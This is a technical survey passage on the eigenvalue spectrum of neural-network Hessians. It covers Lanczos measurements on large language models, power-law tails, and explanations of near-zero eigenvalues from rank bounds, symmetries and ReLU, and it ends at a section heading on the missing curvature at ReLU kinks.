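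The full Hessian spectrum can be calculated exactly only for toy language models. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the full Hessian of a very small GPT that learned to shift each character of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were near zero.

Granziol estimated the spectrum of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had distilled from a stronger model. The table gives all ten Ritz values from a run on a quarter of the Wikitext dataset. The last column is each Ritz value's weight multiplied by 70 billion, the number of parameters.

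| Ritz value | Weight | Eigenvalues it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| −82,222 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 |
| −81,375 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.8 |
| −50,411 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3 |
| −36,873 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.4 |
| −22,339 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 |
| −7,015 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13.7 |
| 0.0145 | 1.0000 | 70 billion |
| 4,249 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 25.9 |
| 11,932 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 |
| 21,408 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.6 |

Nine of the ten Ritz values together account for about 50 directions, and the remaining one represents all the others. By the rule of thumb, this run cannot resolve eigenvalues smaller in magnitude than about 800, so the value 0.0145 is an average over a very large and possibly varied group. The last column contains fractions because a single random vector can overlap with a particular eigenvector by much more or less than the average. The two most negative values may also be copies of one eigenvalue, since Granziol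 did not reorthogonalise.

It matters whether the central value is 0.0145 or zero, because an average of 0.0145 across 70 billion eigenvalues would give a trace of about a billion, far more than the outliers contribute. On a sample of news text, the central Ritz value was 0.0000011, which corresponds to a sum of about 79,000. Granziol expected a different random vector to give a similarly small value on Wikitext, but did not repeat the runs. *HessFormer* notes that "quite flat and flat are very different", and leaves open whether the Hessian has low rank or just very many nearly flat directions.

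The large negative eigenvalues are the most surprising result. Under the quadratic approximation, an eigenvalue of −82,222 means that a step of length 0.001 along its eigenvector lowers the loss by about 0.04. A step of 0.01 would lower it by about 4, which is more than the total loss of a typical language model, so the approximation must become inaccurate before the step reaches that length.

Granziol and Juarev also found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. They used ten steps without reorthogonalisation, on Wikitext passages of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). They take these eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorised the text, and suggest a possible link with hallucination. The spectrum is weak evidence for either claim, because it shows only that the loss on these passages curves sharply downward in some directions. Granziol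 and Juarev call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

The finite-difference step may also have been too small for this run. A vector of length 1 spread over 120 billion weights has entries of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a step of 10⁻⁴ changes a typical weight by 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would leave a weight of 0.02 unchanged. The error analysis accounts for rounding in the gradients but not in the moved weights. Rounding the weights would cause less error for vectors concentrated on fewer weights, as those near an outlier's eigenvector may be.

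In Granziol and Juarev's tests on smaller models, using 30 times as much data barely changed the spectrum of the 160-million-weight model. They also tested whether the curvature of individual layers can be used to approximate that of the whole network. For 28 layers of a model with 0.6 billion weights, they compared each layer's part of Hv with the same part computed after setting v to zero outside that layer. The average relative error was 0.94, so most of the product came from interactions between layers. Pooling the spectra of the layers therefore cannot give the spectrum of the full Hessian.

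### A power-law tail

Meterez and colleagues studied a far smaller language model in much greater depth. Their transformer has 150 million weights, or 168 million with the layers that convert tokens to and from internal vectors. They trained it with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text. After 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they ran 1,200 Lanczos steps on the Hessian and on the Gauss-Newton term. They estimated the position of any given eigenvalue in the ranking and calculated upper and lower limits on it. In tests on artificial matrices with known spectra, the estimates were accurate far down the tail.

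A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the spectrum divided into a head and a tail at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. The eigenvectors in the head lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which gives each token a score. This resembles the link between outliers and classes in image networks, although here the head declines gradually instead of consisting of a few isolated values. The team used only one vocabulary size, so they did not test directly whether the position of the division depends on it.

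Beyond the head, the i-th largest eigenvalue λᵢ follows a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), with α about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton term and 0.65 for the Hessian. A tenfold increase in rank therefore reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of about 9 for the Gauss-Newton term and 4.5 for the Hessian. The fitted exponent did not depend on the batch size. For the Gauss-Newton term, the tails coincided up to a constant factor from about rank 100,000 to rank 10 million.

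With α so close to 1, each tenfold range of ranks in the Gauss-Newton tail contributes about as much to the trace as the one before it. Directions that look flat individually therefore have a significant combined effect on the loss when random noise disturbs all the weights. But the tails coincide only up to about the top 6% of the 168 million eigenvalues, so many of the remaining eigenvalues could be exactly zero.

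Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, also found power laws in well-trained image networks and language models. Papyan had earlier fitted one to the residual term of VGG11 on test data, with a density proportional to |λ|^(−2.7) or |λ|^(−2.2) depending on the method. In terms of rank, those fits correspond to α of about 0.59 and 0.83, on either side of the 0.65 that Meterez and colleagues found for the Hessian. This comparison is only suggestive because the networks and data are so different.

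A power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues cannot replace measuring the tail of the spectrum. In *Correlating Cross-Iteration Noise for DP-SGD using Model Curvature* (2025), curves fitted to the leading eigenvalues matched them well but diverged from the true spectrum further down, where they gave only an upper bound.

### How Adam's rescaling changes the spectrum

Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients. Its steps are therefore limited by the curvature of a rescaled Hessian, in which each row is divided by the average for its weight. Meterez and colleagues estimated the spectra of both the original and rescaled Hessians. Rescaling changed the largest eigenvalues but not the exponent of the tail. With batches of 1,024 sequences, the head associated with the vocabulary disappeared. Their explanation is that Adam can cancel the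 unembedding layer's large curvatures when its gradients come from large batches, but only partly when the batches are small.

Both versions of the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. In the rescaled version, these were as large in magnitude as the positive eigenvalues at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first of the two layers in each of the transformer's feed-forward blocks. The team suspects that the cause is units that are almost never active. The gradients for such a unit's weights are nearly always zero, so Adam's running average also falls towards zero, and dividing by it magnifies any remaining curvature. If this is the cause, these eigenvalues are large more because of the rescaling than because of any steep descent in the original loss.

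### Near a minimum, or at the end of a budget?

These networks were in quite different states when researchers measured them.

| Network | Lanczos steps | Factor resolved | State when measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, 28 million weights | 128 | 16,000 | After 200 to 350 passes through the training data |
| Transformer, 150 million weights | 1,200 | 1.4 million | At the end of a budget of 3 billion tokens |
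| DeepSeek's Llama model, 70 billion weights | 10 | 100 | Finished model, on text chosen by the researcher |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 120 billion weights | 10 | 100 | Finished model, on text chosen by the researchers |

The image classifiers are closest to a minimum. Papyan reduced the learning rate twice during training and chose its initial value from 100 candidates, but some negative eigenvalues remained. Weight decay may be part of the reason. Papyan trained with this penalty on large weights but left it out of the measured Hessian. The penalty adds 0.0005 to every eigenvalue, so at an exact minimum of the penalised loss, the Hessian without it could still have eigenvalues as low as −0.0005.

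The spectra of the two largest language models were measured on a different loss from the one that training reduced. A model can be near a minimum for its own training data but on a slope or saddle for other text. Granziol found some evidence of this in Pythia, a model with 12 billion weights and a known training set. The negative eigenvalues disappeared when Granziol used a larger sample of the training set. On Wikipedia text, which Granziol treats as outside the training set, a larger sample made all the eigenvalues smaller but left large negative ones. The spectra of the 70- and 120-billion-weight models therefore cannot show whether either model finished training near a minimum.

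Training of the 150-million-weight transformer stopped because its budget ran out. Its spectrum changed little over the second half of training, but a stable spectrum does not imply a zero gradient. Meterez and colleagues ran the Lanczos algorithm again with the gradient as the starting vector, which shows how the gradient divides among the eigenvectors. In a quadratic model, the loss reduction still available along an eigenvector is the squared slope in that direction divided by twice the eigenvalue. For the Gauss-Newton term, this reduction fell with eigenvalue rank i only as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2) in the part of the tail they could resolve. Each tenfold range of ranks there holds six to eight times as much potential improvement as the range before it, so considerable improvement was still available along the many directions of low curvature when training stopped.

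## Mathematical explanations of the many near-zero eigenvalues

Many directions in weight space have almost no curvature, possibly because the training set contains too few examples to create curvature in every direction or because many of the weights are redundant. Depth, the composition of the data or chance could also concentrate the curvature in a few directions. Several of these explanations predict exact numbers of zero or large eigenvalues, which can be compared with the spectra of particular networks.

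### Too few examples

A single training example creates Gauss-Newton curvature in only a few directions. Its contribution is JᵀAJ, where A is the C × C matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the network's C outputs. The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor, so the contribution has at most C non-zero eigenvalues, however many weights the network has.

Cross-entropy lowers this limit by one. Its A is diag(q) − qqᵀ, where q is the vector of predicted class probabilities and diag(q) is the diagonal matrix of these probabilities. Multiplying A by a vector of ones gives q − q = 0, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the rank of A is at most C − 1. This happens because adding the same number to every output score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

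The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so the Gauss-Newton term for n examples has rank at most n(C − 1). If the network has p weights, at least p − n(C − 1) of the term's eigenvalues are zero.

A network with 784 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs has 15,880 weights and 30 biases, or 15,910 parameters in all. With 1,000 images the rank is at most 9,000, so at least 6,910 eigenvalues are zero. Each additional image lowers this minimum by nine, and from 1,768 images onwards the bound no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues. With all 60,000 MNIST training images, n(C − 1) is 540,000, about 34 times the number of parameters.

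Sagun and colleagues used this argument in 2017 to explain part of the bulk. It works best for large image classifiers. For VGG11, which has 28 million weights, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 limit the rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix to 450,000, so more than 98% of its eigenvalues must be zero. This fits Papyan's finding that most of the bulk on training data came from the residual term, to which the bound does not apply.

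The bound on the rank of the Gauss-Newton term cannot explain the near-zero eigenvalues in general. The 2016 MNIST network had 8,070 weights and 1,000 training images, so the bound of 9,000 did not require any zero eigenvalues, yet almost all of them were at or near zero. In a language model, every predicted token counts as an example. With 150 million weights and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the bound stops requiring zeros after about 20,000 tokens of text. The expected loss that Arjevani studies is equivalent to an infinite training set, yet 12 of the 18 eigenvalues in the smallest network are zero. Arjevani also finds many zeros at points where the residual term is far from negligible, which an argument about the Gauss-Newton term alone cannot explain.

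### Redundant weights

Flat directions also arise when different weights compute the same function. The simplest case is a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x, with d inputs, h hidden units and C outputs. It has h(d + C) weights, but the output depends only on the product W₂W₁, which has Cd entries.

For any h × h matrix A, replacing W₁ with e^(αA)W₁ and W₂ with W₂e^(−αA) leaves the output unchanged for every α, because the two exponentials cancel in the product. At α = 0 the weights move in the direction (AW₁, −W₂A), which is therefore a null direction of the Gauss-Newton term at any weights, and of the full Hessian wherever the gradient is zero. A diagonal A rescales the hidden units, an antisymmetric A rotates them into one another, and a symmetric A with zeros on its diagonal stretches some combinations of units while shrinking others. In the two-weight example, A is a single number,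 and the null direction at a = b = 1 is (1, −1).

When h = d, the d² independent choices of A give d² null directions, and the other dC eigenvalues are generally positive. Kühn and Rosenow construct a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors for these zero eigenvalues. For a linear network of any depth, the Gauss-Newton matrix generally has q(d + C − q) non-zero eigenvalues, where q is the smallest layer width, counting the inputs and outputs as layers. Both counts assume squared loss, full-rank weight matrices and inputs that vary in every direction.

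With ReLU between the layers, the rescalings are the only exact continuous symmetries of the hidden units that remain. Cross-entropy adds more exact zeros, because adding the same amount to all the weights from one hidden unit to the outputs shifts every output score equally, which leaves the loss unchanged. The table compares how many zeros these arguments guarantee in the Gauss-Newton term. The full Hessian also has the rescaling zeros at critical points and the shift zeros everywhere. The last row is a network with two hidden layers and no biases that Kühn and Rosenow trained on CIFAR-10.

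| Layer widths | Training images | Weights | Zeros from too few examples | Zeros from exact symmetries | Zeros if ReLU is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784, 20, 10 | 1,000 | 15,910 | 6,910 | 41 | 8,845 |
| 784, 20, 10 | 60,000 | 15,910 | 0 | 41 | 8,845 |
| 3,072, 128, 128, 10 | 50,000 | 410,880 | 0 | 384 | 383,232 |

Exact symmetries make well under 1% of the eigenvalues zero in both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 ReLU networks. Removing ReLU would raise that share to 56% for MNIST and 93% for CIFAR-10.

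### How ReLU lifts the zeros

Kühn and Rosenow argue that most of the bulk consists of these former zeros, which ReLU raises to small positive values. They use a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε. It is linear at ε = 0 and becomes the ordinary ReLU at ε = 1. For an input z, its output is

(1 − ε/2)z + (ε/2)|z|.

A two-layer network therefore splits into a linear part and an absolute-value part. Reversing the sign of the input x reverses the derivatives of the linear part but leaves those of the other part unchanged. Gaussian inputs are as likely to be x as −x, so the products between the two parts cancel on average. At a minimum with zero loss, this leaves

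H = (1 − ε/2)²H_linear + (ε/2)²H_absolute.

The linear part contributes nothing along its own null directions, so the curvature there grows in proportion to ε², even though the network itself changes in proportion to ε.

This accounts for the spectrum of the 460-weight network. Its linear version has 400 zero eigenvalues and 60 positive ones. As ε rises to 1, the 20 zeros from rescaling stay at zero, three others grow until they join the large eigenvalues, and the remaining 377 form the bulk. Almost all of the bulk follows the ε² rule up to the full ReLU at ε = 1. The nonlinearity is no longer weak at that point, since both parts of the formula have the same coefficient, ¼. The lifted eigenvalues are therefore small only if the absolute-value part has little curvature in those directions. The small-ε argument does not guarantee this, but the calculation confirms it for this network.

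Kühn and Rosenow test this more directly by computing how much of the squared length of each eigenvector of the ReLU network's Hessian lies in the null space of the linear network's Hessian. For a random vector, this share would be about 0.87, since 400 of the 460 directions are in that space. It is close to 0 for the 60 leading eigenvectors, which are associated with the linear network's curvature, and close to 1 for those in the bulk. With a second hidden layer, the separation is weaker (the share is about 0.2 for the leading eigenvectors), and most eigenvalues depart from the ε² rule before ε reaches 1.

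The CIFAR-10 network is the main test on real data. The images add flat directions, because weights attached to inputs that hardly vary have little effect on the output. Kühn and Rosenow therefore rescaled the images so that the 100 directions of greatest variation had equal variance and the rest had much less. With 10 classes, the linear version of the network should then have 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature. As expected, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the trained ReLU network, apart from nine outliers, had almost no overlap with the linear version's null space, and later eigenvectors lay almost entirely within it.

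A random vector would score 0.998 on this test, so the high scores in the bulk are weak evidence, and the evidence comes mainly from the low scores of the leading 900 eigenvectors. Only the top 5,000 eigenvectors could feasibly be computed, but they covered about 95% of the 900-dimensional space. The other 406,000 or so share the remaining 5%, so on average they must lie almost entirely in the null space. With the original images, coverage was still 88%, but the scores rose gradually and the eigenvalues showed no break at the 900th. The sharp division therefore depends partly on how the images were prepared.

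A small convolutional network gives a test with a much lower baseline. It has a kernel of 11 weights, 190 output weights and no activation function. If its input wraps around at the ends, the network has 11 continuous symmetries, but with ordinary boundaries only one is exact. Even so, the eigenvectors for the 11 smallest eigenvalues lie almost entirely within the space of the original symmetries, whereas a random vector's overlap with that space would be about 0.055. This supports the general idea that broken symmetries leave directions of low curvature, but not the particular claim about ReLU.

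### Flat directions beyond the weight symmetries

Arjevani reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that, in the settings studied, weight symmetries generally account for only a vanishing share of the null directions. The two-cluster problem is an exception. In its 12-weight version without biases, rescaling and output shifts account for six of the eight zero eigenvalues. In the regression task with two hidden layers of d units, however, rescaling accounts for only 2d of the d(d + 2) zeros, which is 20 of 120 when d = 10 and about 2% when d = 100.

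The other d² zeros arise because the second hidden layer is effectively linear at these minima. Its weights are positive and its inputs, which come from ReLU units, cannot be negative, so its units stay active. The d² + 2d + 1 weights and biases after the first hidden layer therefore affect the output only through d + 1 combinations, which leaves d² + d null directions. Rescaling the first layer adds another d, for a total of d(d + 2).

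Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a symmetry. Arjevani counts only transformations that preserve the network's function at all weights. The extra d² directions come from the same redundancy that Kühn and Rosenow find in linear networks, but this redundancy holds only in the part of weight space where the second layer's units are always active. Arjevani proves that the full Hessian has at least d(d − 1) zero eigenvalues at almost every point there, even where the gradient is not zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, removes these zero eigenvalues.

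In the first hidden layer of the same network, whose units do switch on and off, ReLU breaks symmetries more strongly. When the first-layer weights form the identity matrix, adding a matrix with zeros on its diagonal and columns that sum to zero would not affect a linear version of the network. With ReLU, such changes give the 231-weight network its 71 moderate eigenvalues, which are about 0.18 for antisymmetric matrices and 0.82 for symmetric ones.

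### Symmetry at a nearby reference

A highly uneven spectrum does not require a small training set or an enormous network. In *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, Arjevani and Field (2020) studied two-layer ReLU networks with d Gaussian inputs and k ≤ d hidden units, trained to reproduce another network. They analyzed several families of spurious minima, which are local minima with a higher loss than the best one. At these minima, they proved that all but O(d) of the dk Hessian eigenvalues concentrate near zero, and that at least a number proportional to d grow in proportion to k.

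For deeper networks, Arjevani looks for symmetries of the Hessian itself. Each is an invertible matrix g for which gᵀHg = H, so it turns any change in the weights into another with the same curvature. If g also preserves lengths, it turns each eigenvector into one with the same eigenvalue. A Hessian with enough of these symmetries must have many repeated eigenvalues. Most realistic problems are not symmetric enough, so Arjevani modifies the network or the data slightly, works out the spectrum of this more symmetric problem, and then tracks how the eigenvalues change on returning to the original.

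In the two-cluster problem, swapping the two input coordinates leaves both clusters unchanged. It also leaves the network's output at the minimum unchanged, because the network uses only the sum of the coordinates. If the first-layer weights are changed, swapping the two columns of that change has the same effect on the output as swapping the coordinates of every input. The loss, averaged over the data, therefore has the same curvature along the original change and the swapped one. This symmetry depends on both the network and the data, and rescaling or reordering the hidden units would not reveal it.

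When the two outputs share one bias, symmetries like this force the six positive eigenvalues into three equal pairs. Giving each output its own bias adds one weight and breaks part of the symmetry. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, adding one row and column to a symmetric matrix gives new eigenvalues that alternate with the old ones. If two old eigenvalues both equal a, the new eigenvalue between them must also equal a. One member of each pair therefore keeps its old value, while the other either stays the same or increases. Two pairs split and the third stays equal, which gives the positive eigenvalues of the 18-weight network.

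The same approach predicts many near-zero eigenvalues before training begins. Reordering the units in either hidden layer does not change the Hessian averaged over random starting weights. This average Hessian therefore has an eigenvalue of order 1/h or smaller that repeats at least (h − 1)² times, where h is the width of each hidden layer. For the widest two-cluster network from 2016, with 18 units per hidden layer, that is at least 289 of the 434 eigenvalues. Arjevani proves that, as h grows, the share of near-zero eigenvalues at a single random starting point approaches 100%.

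The evidence from real images is weaker. Arjevani trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST and found approximate symmetries between the ten digits in its hidden layers. These symmetries do not preserve ordinary lengths in weight space, so they do not force the usual Hessian eigenvalues to repeat. When Arjevani used a different measure of length that respects the symmetry, the eigenvalues formed narrow bands, which spread into clusters as the measure returned to the ordinary one. The comparison covers only the last layer and the last two layers together, and in the second case Arjevani fitted the coordinates to improve the symmetry. The results show that hidden symmetries can shape the spectrum of a network trained on real data, but not that they explain most of the bulk of that spectrum.

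### Why outliers track classes

The rank bound also helps explain the outliers, once similar examples are grouped. If all examples in a class had the same derivatives and predicted probabilities, C classes would supply only C distinct contributions, and the Gauss-Newton term would have at most C(C − 1) non-zero eigenvalues, however many examples there were. For ten classes the limit is 90, close to the 100 outliers in Papyan's more detailed scheme (1 + 9 + 90). Real examples differ within each class, which adds many smaller eigenvalues.

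Symmetry explains why one outlier is often larger than the other C − 1, where C is the number of classes. Suppose each class contributes one direction, and the classes are interchangeable. The curvature among these directions is then a C × C matrix with one value, a, along its diagonal and another, b, everywhere else. Moving all the classes together has eigenvalue a + (C − 1)b, which occurs once, and differences between classes have eigenvalue a − b, which occurs C − 1 times. With C = 10, a = 2 and b = 1, there is one eigenvalue of 11 and nine of 1. Real classes are not perfectly interchangeable, so the repeated eigenvalue splits into separate outliers, as happens in Arjevani's model when the cluster centres move to random positions.

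ReLU also helps make the common direction steep. Its outputs are never negative, so the derivatives of the network's outputs have a non-zero average over the inputs. This average contributes a part of rank C to the Gauss-Newton term under squared loss, or C − 1 with softmax, the function that turns output scores into probabilities. That part produces the three extra outliers in the 460-weight network and the nine in the CIFAR-10 network. For a two-layer ReLU network with one output and a particular set of weights, Kühn and Rosenow prove that the leading eigenvector lines up with the average derivative as the width grows.

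But the number of outputs cannot fully explain the number of outliers, because Arjevani's regression task has many outliers and only one output. The average derivative can explain the largest outlier but not the others. The input coordinates in this task are interchangeable, so they play a role similar to that of classes in classification. The number of outliers follows the number of classes when classes are the main source of structure in the derivatives.

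### Depth and class proportions in linear networks

In a deep linear network, a gap between large and small eigenvalues can appear even when the data are perfectly even. Suppose the inputs have unit variance in every direction, and the layers are balanced, meaning that their singular vectors line up and they share the same non-zero singular values. (A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches space along one of its principal directions.) For L layers and squared loss, the formula that Singh and colleagues derive for the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues is equivalent to

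λᵢⱼ = sᵢ^(2(L−1)) + sᵢ^(2(L−2))sⱼ² + … + sⱼ^(2(L−1)),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are two of the singular values. There are L terms, one for each layer. If both singular values equal s, the sum is L·s^(2(L−1)). If one of them is zero, only a single term remains, and the eigenvalue is L times smaller.

This mechanism underlies the main theorem of Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*. If the correct input-output map has r non-zero singular values, all equal to s, the top group contains r² eigenvalues. For example, late in training, a network with four layers of 10 × 10 weights, r = 3 and s = 1 has nine Hessian eigenvalues close to 4, 42 close to 1 and 349 close to zero. In simulations with two to seven layers, the ratio of the eigenvalues in the top group to those in the second closely matched the number of layers, L.

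The proof assumes squared loss, gradient descent with a small learning rate, and hidden layers at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. It also requires starting weights that are balanced and already aligned with the correct map, and singular values that stay close together. Under these conditions, a gap can appear without uneven data. But Deng and colleagues use "bulk" for the middle group of eigenvalues, which are only L times smaller than the top group, and they leave the zero eigenvalues out of the comparison. In a seven-layer network, this gives a ratio of seven, far below the ratios of thousands or more in measured spectra. The data also determine r, which sets the number of large eigenvalues.

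Singh and colleagues examine how the data set the size of the largest eigenvalue. For balanced layers, equally varied inputs and a network that implements the least-squares solution, they find that the sharpness is at most

L · v^(1/L) · α^(1 − 1/L),

where v is the input variance and α is the share of examples in the largest class. The network reaches this value if it fits every label exactly. With two layers, v = 1 and ten equal classes, the result is 0.63. If one class has half the examples, it rises to 1.41. The class shares enter because, with labels coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, they are the squared singular values of the label matrix divided by the number of examples.

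The prediction remained qualitatively correct with ordinary unbalanced initial weights, even with tanh added. It failed with raw inputs, where sharpness no longer varied consistently with the largest class share. The formula also implies that sharpness does not depend on the number of examples, but the 2021 paper on the edge of stability found that sharpness increased with that number. The formula is therefore more useful as evidence that class proportions can affect sharpness than for predicting sharpness on ordinary datasets.

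Singh and colleagues undercount the non-zero eigenvalues. They put the maximum for a deep network at q², where q is the smallest layer width, but this omits the eigenvalues for which only one of the two singular values is zero. For a linear version of the CIFAR-10 network with squared loss, q² is 100, while the general count, q(d + C − q), is 30,720.

### Random matrices

Another approach is to model the Hessian as a large random matrix. In a simple version, each example contributes a random gradient to the Gauss-Newton term. With one output and fewer examples than weights, this gives the same number of zero eigenvalues as the rank bound. The residual term is a symmetric matrix with independent random entries, whose eigenvalues follow a semicircle centred on zero as the matrix grows. If the semicircle extends from −2σ to 2σ, adding curvature of strength θ in one fixed direction creates an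 outlier at θ + σ²/θ, but only when θ is greater than σ.

Such models can reproduce a bulk with separate outliers. They also fit the nearly symmetric residual spectrum that Papyan measured on VGG11's training data. But the semicircle ends abruptly, so it doesn't match the power-law tail that Papyan found on test data. Matrix entries drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution can produce such a tail, but that assumes the feature the model is meant to explain.

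Arjevani raises further objections to random-matrix models. Random-matrix results usually describe the limit of very large matrices, but the same pattern appears in networks with 18 weights. The models also start from an assumed distribution of matrices, so they do not explain why the Hessian at a particular minimum has the eigenvalues it does. Some borrow their assumptions from the physics of glassy materials, and other researchers have questioned whether trained networks behave like those materials. Random matrices could still describe the noise in a large spectrum, but the objections are more damaging if the models are meant to explain where the flat directions come from.

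### Which explanations are compatible?

Too few examples and redundant weights both limit the rank of the Gauss-Newton term. They can occur together, in which case the smaller limit applies. In the linear version of the 784-20-10 network, redundancy limits the rank to 7,065. With 500 images, the number of examples limits it further, to 4,500, but with 1,000 images, redundancy sets the smaller limit.

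The two symmetry explanations are also largely compatible. Units that are active on every input preserve the linear redundancy exactly, while units that switch on and off make some of the zero eigenvalues positive. The size of these positive eigenvalues has to be calculated or measured for each network. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that many stay small after ordinary training, although low-variance inputs also contribute to the near-zero eigenvalues.

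Depth and data likewise affect different parts of the same formula for linear networks. The results conflict only with the stronger claim that either alone is sufficient. Deng and colleagues show that a gap can arise without uneven data, but Singh and colleagues' prediction fails on raw inputs, which shows that depth and class shares do not determine the sharpness of real networks.

None of these explanations, including the rank bound, predicts the power-law exponents of 0.96 and 0.65 that Meterez and colleagues measured in a transformer. The redundancy argument gives the number of flat directions but not how quickly the remaining eigenvalues decline.

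The random-matrix and symmetry explanations conflict over the fine structure of the spectrum. The usual random matrices with continuously distributed entries have no repeated eigenvalues except at zero, whereas an exact symmetry forces some eigenvalues to repeat, and a slightly broken symmetry leaves them in tight clusters. The exact spectra of artificial problems fit the symmetry explanation better. The question is open for large networks because the Lanczos method merges neighbouring eigenvalues in the bulk, where the two explanations differ most.

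## What the second derivative of a ReLU network means

Many of the spectra described so far come from networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. This causes three problems for the Hessian. At an activation boundary, where some unit's input is exactly zero on some example, the Hessian may not exist. Away from these boundaries the Hessian exists but omits curvature that the jumps in slope produce on average over many examples. Software must also return some value at z = 0, and by convention it returns a second derivative of zero.

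### Points without a Hessian

A single unit with one weight b and an input fixed at 1 outputs ReLU(b). With the squared loss and a target of 1, the slope of the loss at b = 0 is 0 on the left and −1 on the right, so the gradient does not exist there. With a target of 0, the loss is ½ReLU(b)². Its slope at b = 0 is 0 on both sides, but its second derivative is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. In general, the Hessian is continuous inside a region where the same units stay active. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) uses the same two functions, differentiated with respect to the input instead of a weight, to show that the Hessian need not extend continuously to the region's boundary.

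The number of one-sided Hessians can grow very quickly. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently Testing Local Optimality and Escaping Saddles for ReLU Networks*, analyse networks with one hidden layer. If an example gives a hidden unit an input of exactly zero, half of the possible weight changes switch the unit on for that example and the other half leave it off. M such coincidences divide the surroundings of the point into as many as 2^M regions, each with its own gradient and its own matrix of second derivatives. The usual Taylor expansion then becomes

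L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g(d)ᵀd + ½dᵀH(d)d,

where g and H depend on the direction of the step d, though not on its length. At a local minimum, no direction can have a negative slope, and no direction with zero slope can have negative curvature. A single list of eigenvalues cannot express these conditions, because different directions belong to different matrices.

Thirty coincidences would create up to a billion regions. Yun and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids checking them one by one. Neighbouring regions share edges, so only 2M edge directions need a slope test. The computation needed for the curvature test grows exponentially with the number of boundary examples that have an edge of zero slope, but in their experiments this number was zero or very small. They leave a proper numerical implementation to future work.

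### Averaging before or after differentiating

Arjevani uses a function of one weight to illustrate the second problem. Let X be a standard normal random variable, and let F(w) be the mean of ReLU(X − w). For any fixed X, ReLU(X − w) falls with slope −1 until w reaches X and is flat after that, so its second derivative is zero except at w = X. Automatic differentiation therefore returns a second derivative of 0 for every sample, and the average is 0 for any number of samples.

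Yet F is smooth. Its slope at w is minus the probability that X exceeds w. Increasing w by a small amount h lowers that probability by about φ(w)h, where φ is the normal density, so F″(w) = φ(w). At w = 0 the true curvature is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. Differentiating before averaging gives the correct first derivative of F but not the correct second derivative.

A finite difference can nearly recover the missing curvature from 1,000 samples. The slope of the sample average at w is minus the fraction of samples above w, so it is constant between samples and rises by 0.001 at each one. On average, about 40 samples fall between w = −0.05 and w = 0.05, so the slope rises by about 0.04 over that interval. Dividing by the interval's width of 0.1 gives a curvature of about 0.4. The number of samples in the interval has a standard deviation of about six, so a typical set of samples gives an estimate between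 0.34 and 0.46.

| Width of the difference | Kinks crossed, on average | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.399 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.399 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.399 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 383 | 0.383 | 0.015 |

At a width of 0.001, about two thirds of sample sets have no kink in the interval and give an estimate of exactly zero, as automatic differentiation does. At a width of 1, the random error is small, but the curvature changes across the interval, which biases the estimate. A useful interval is wide enough to contain many kinks but narrow enough that their density doesn't change much across it.

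*Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) calls the two quantities the regular Hessian and the population Hessian. The regular Hessian is the average of the second derivatives of each example's loss, with the pattern of active units held fixed. The population Hessian is the second derivative of the loss after it has been averaged over the data distribution. In Arjevani's example, the regular Hessian is 0 and the population Hessian is 0.399. The difference between them is the contribution of the activation boundaries. We can write this contribution directly by treating ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, a spike of zero width and area 1. Averaging these spikes over the data gives the density of kinks at w.

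Both Hessians are valid, but for steps of different lengths. For a finite training set, the regular Hessian is the exact Hessian of the training loss at every point not on a boundary, but it describes the loss only over steps too short to switch any unit on or off. With 1,000 samples, the kink nearest to w = 0 is on average about 0.001 away. The population Hessian describes the average loss over steps that cross many boundaries and are still short enough for a quadratic approximation.

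In Arjevani's example, automatic differentiation still gives a second derivative of 0 with a million samples, so collecting more data does not bring it closer to the second derivative of the expected loss. Arjevani therefore warns that the sample-averaged Hessians common in empirical studies need not converge to the Hessian of the expected loss.

### The size and sign of the missing curvature

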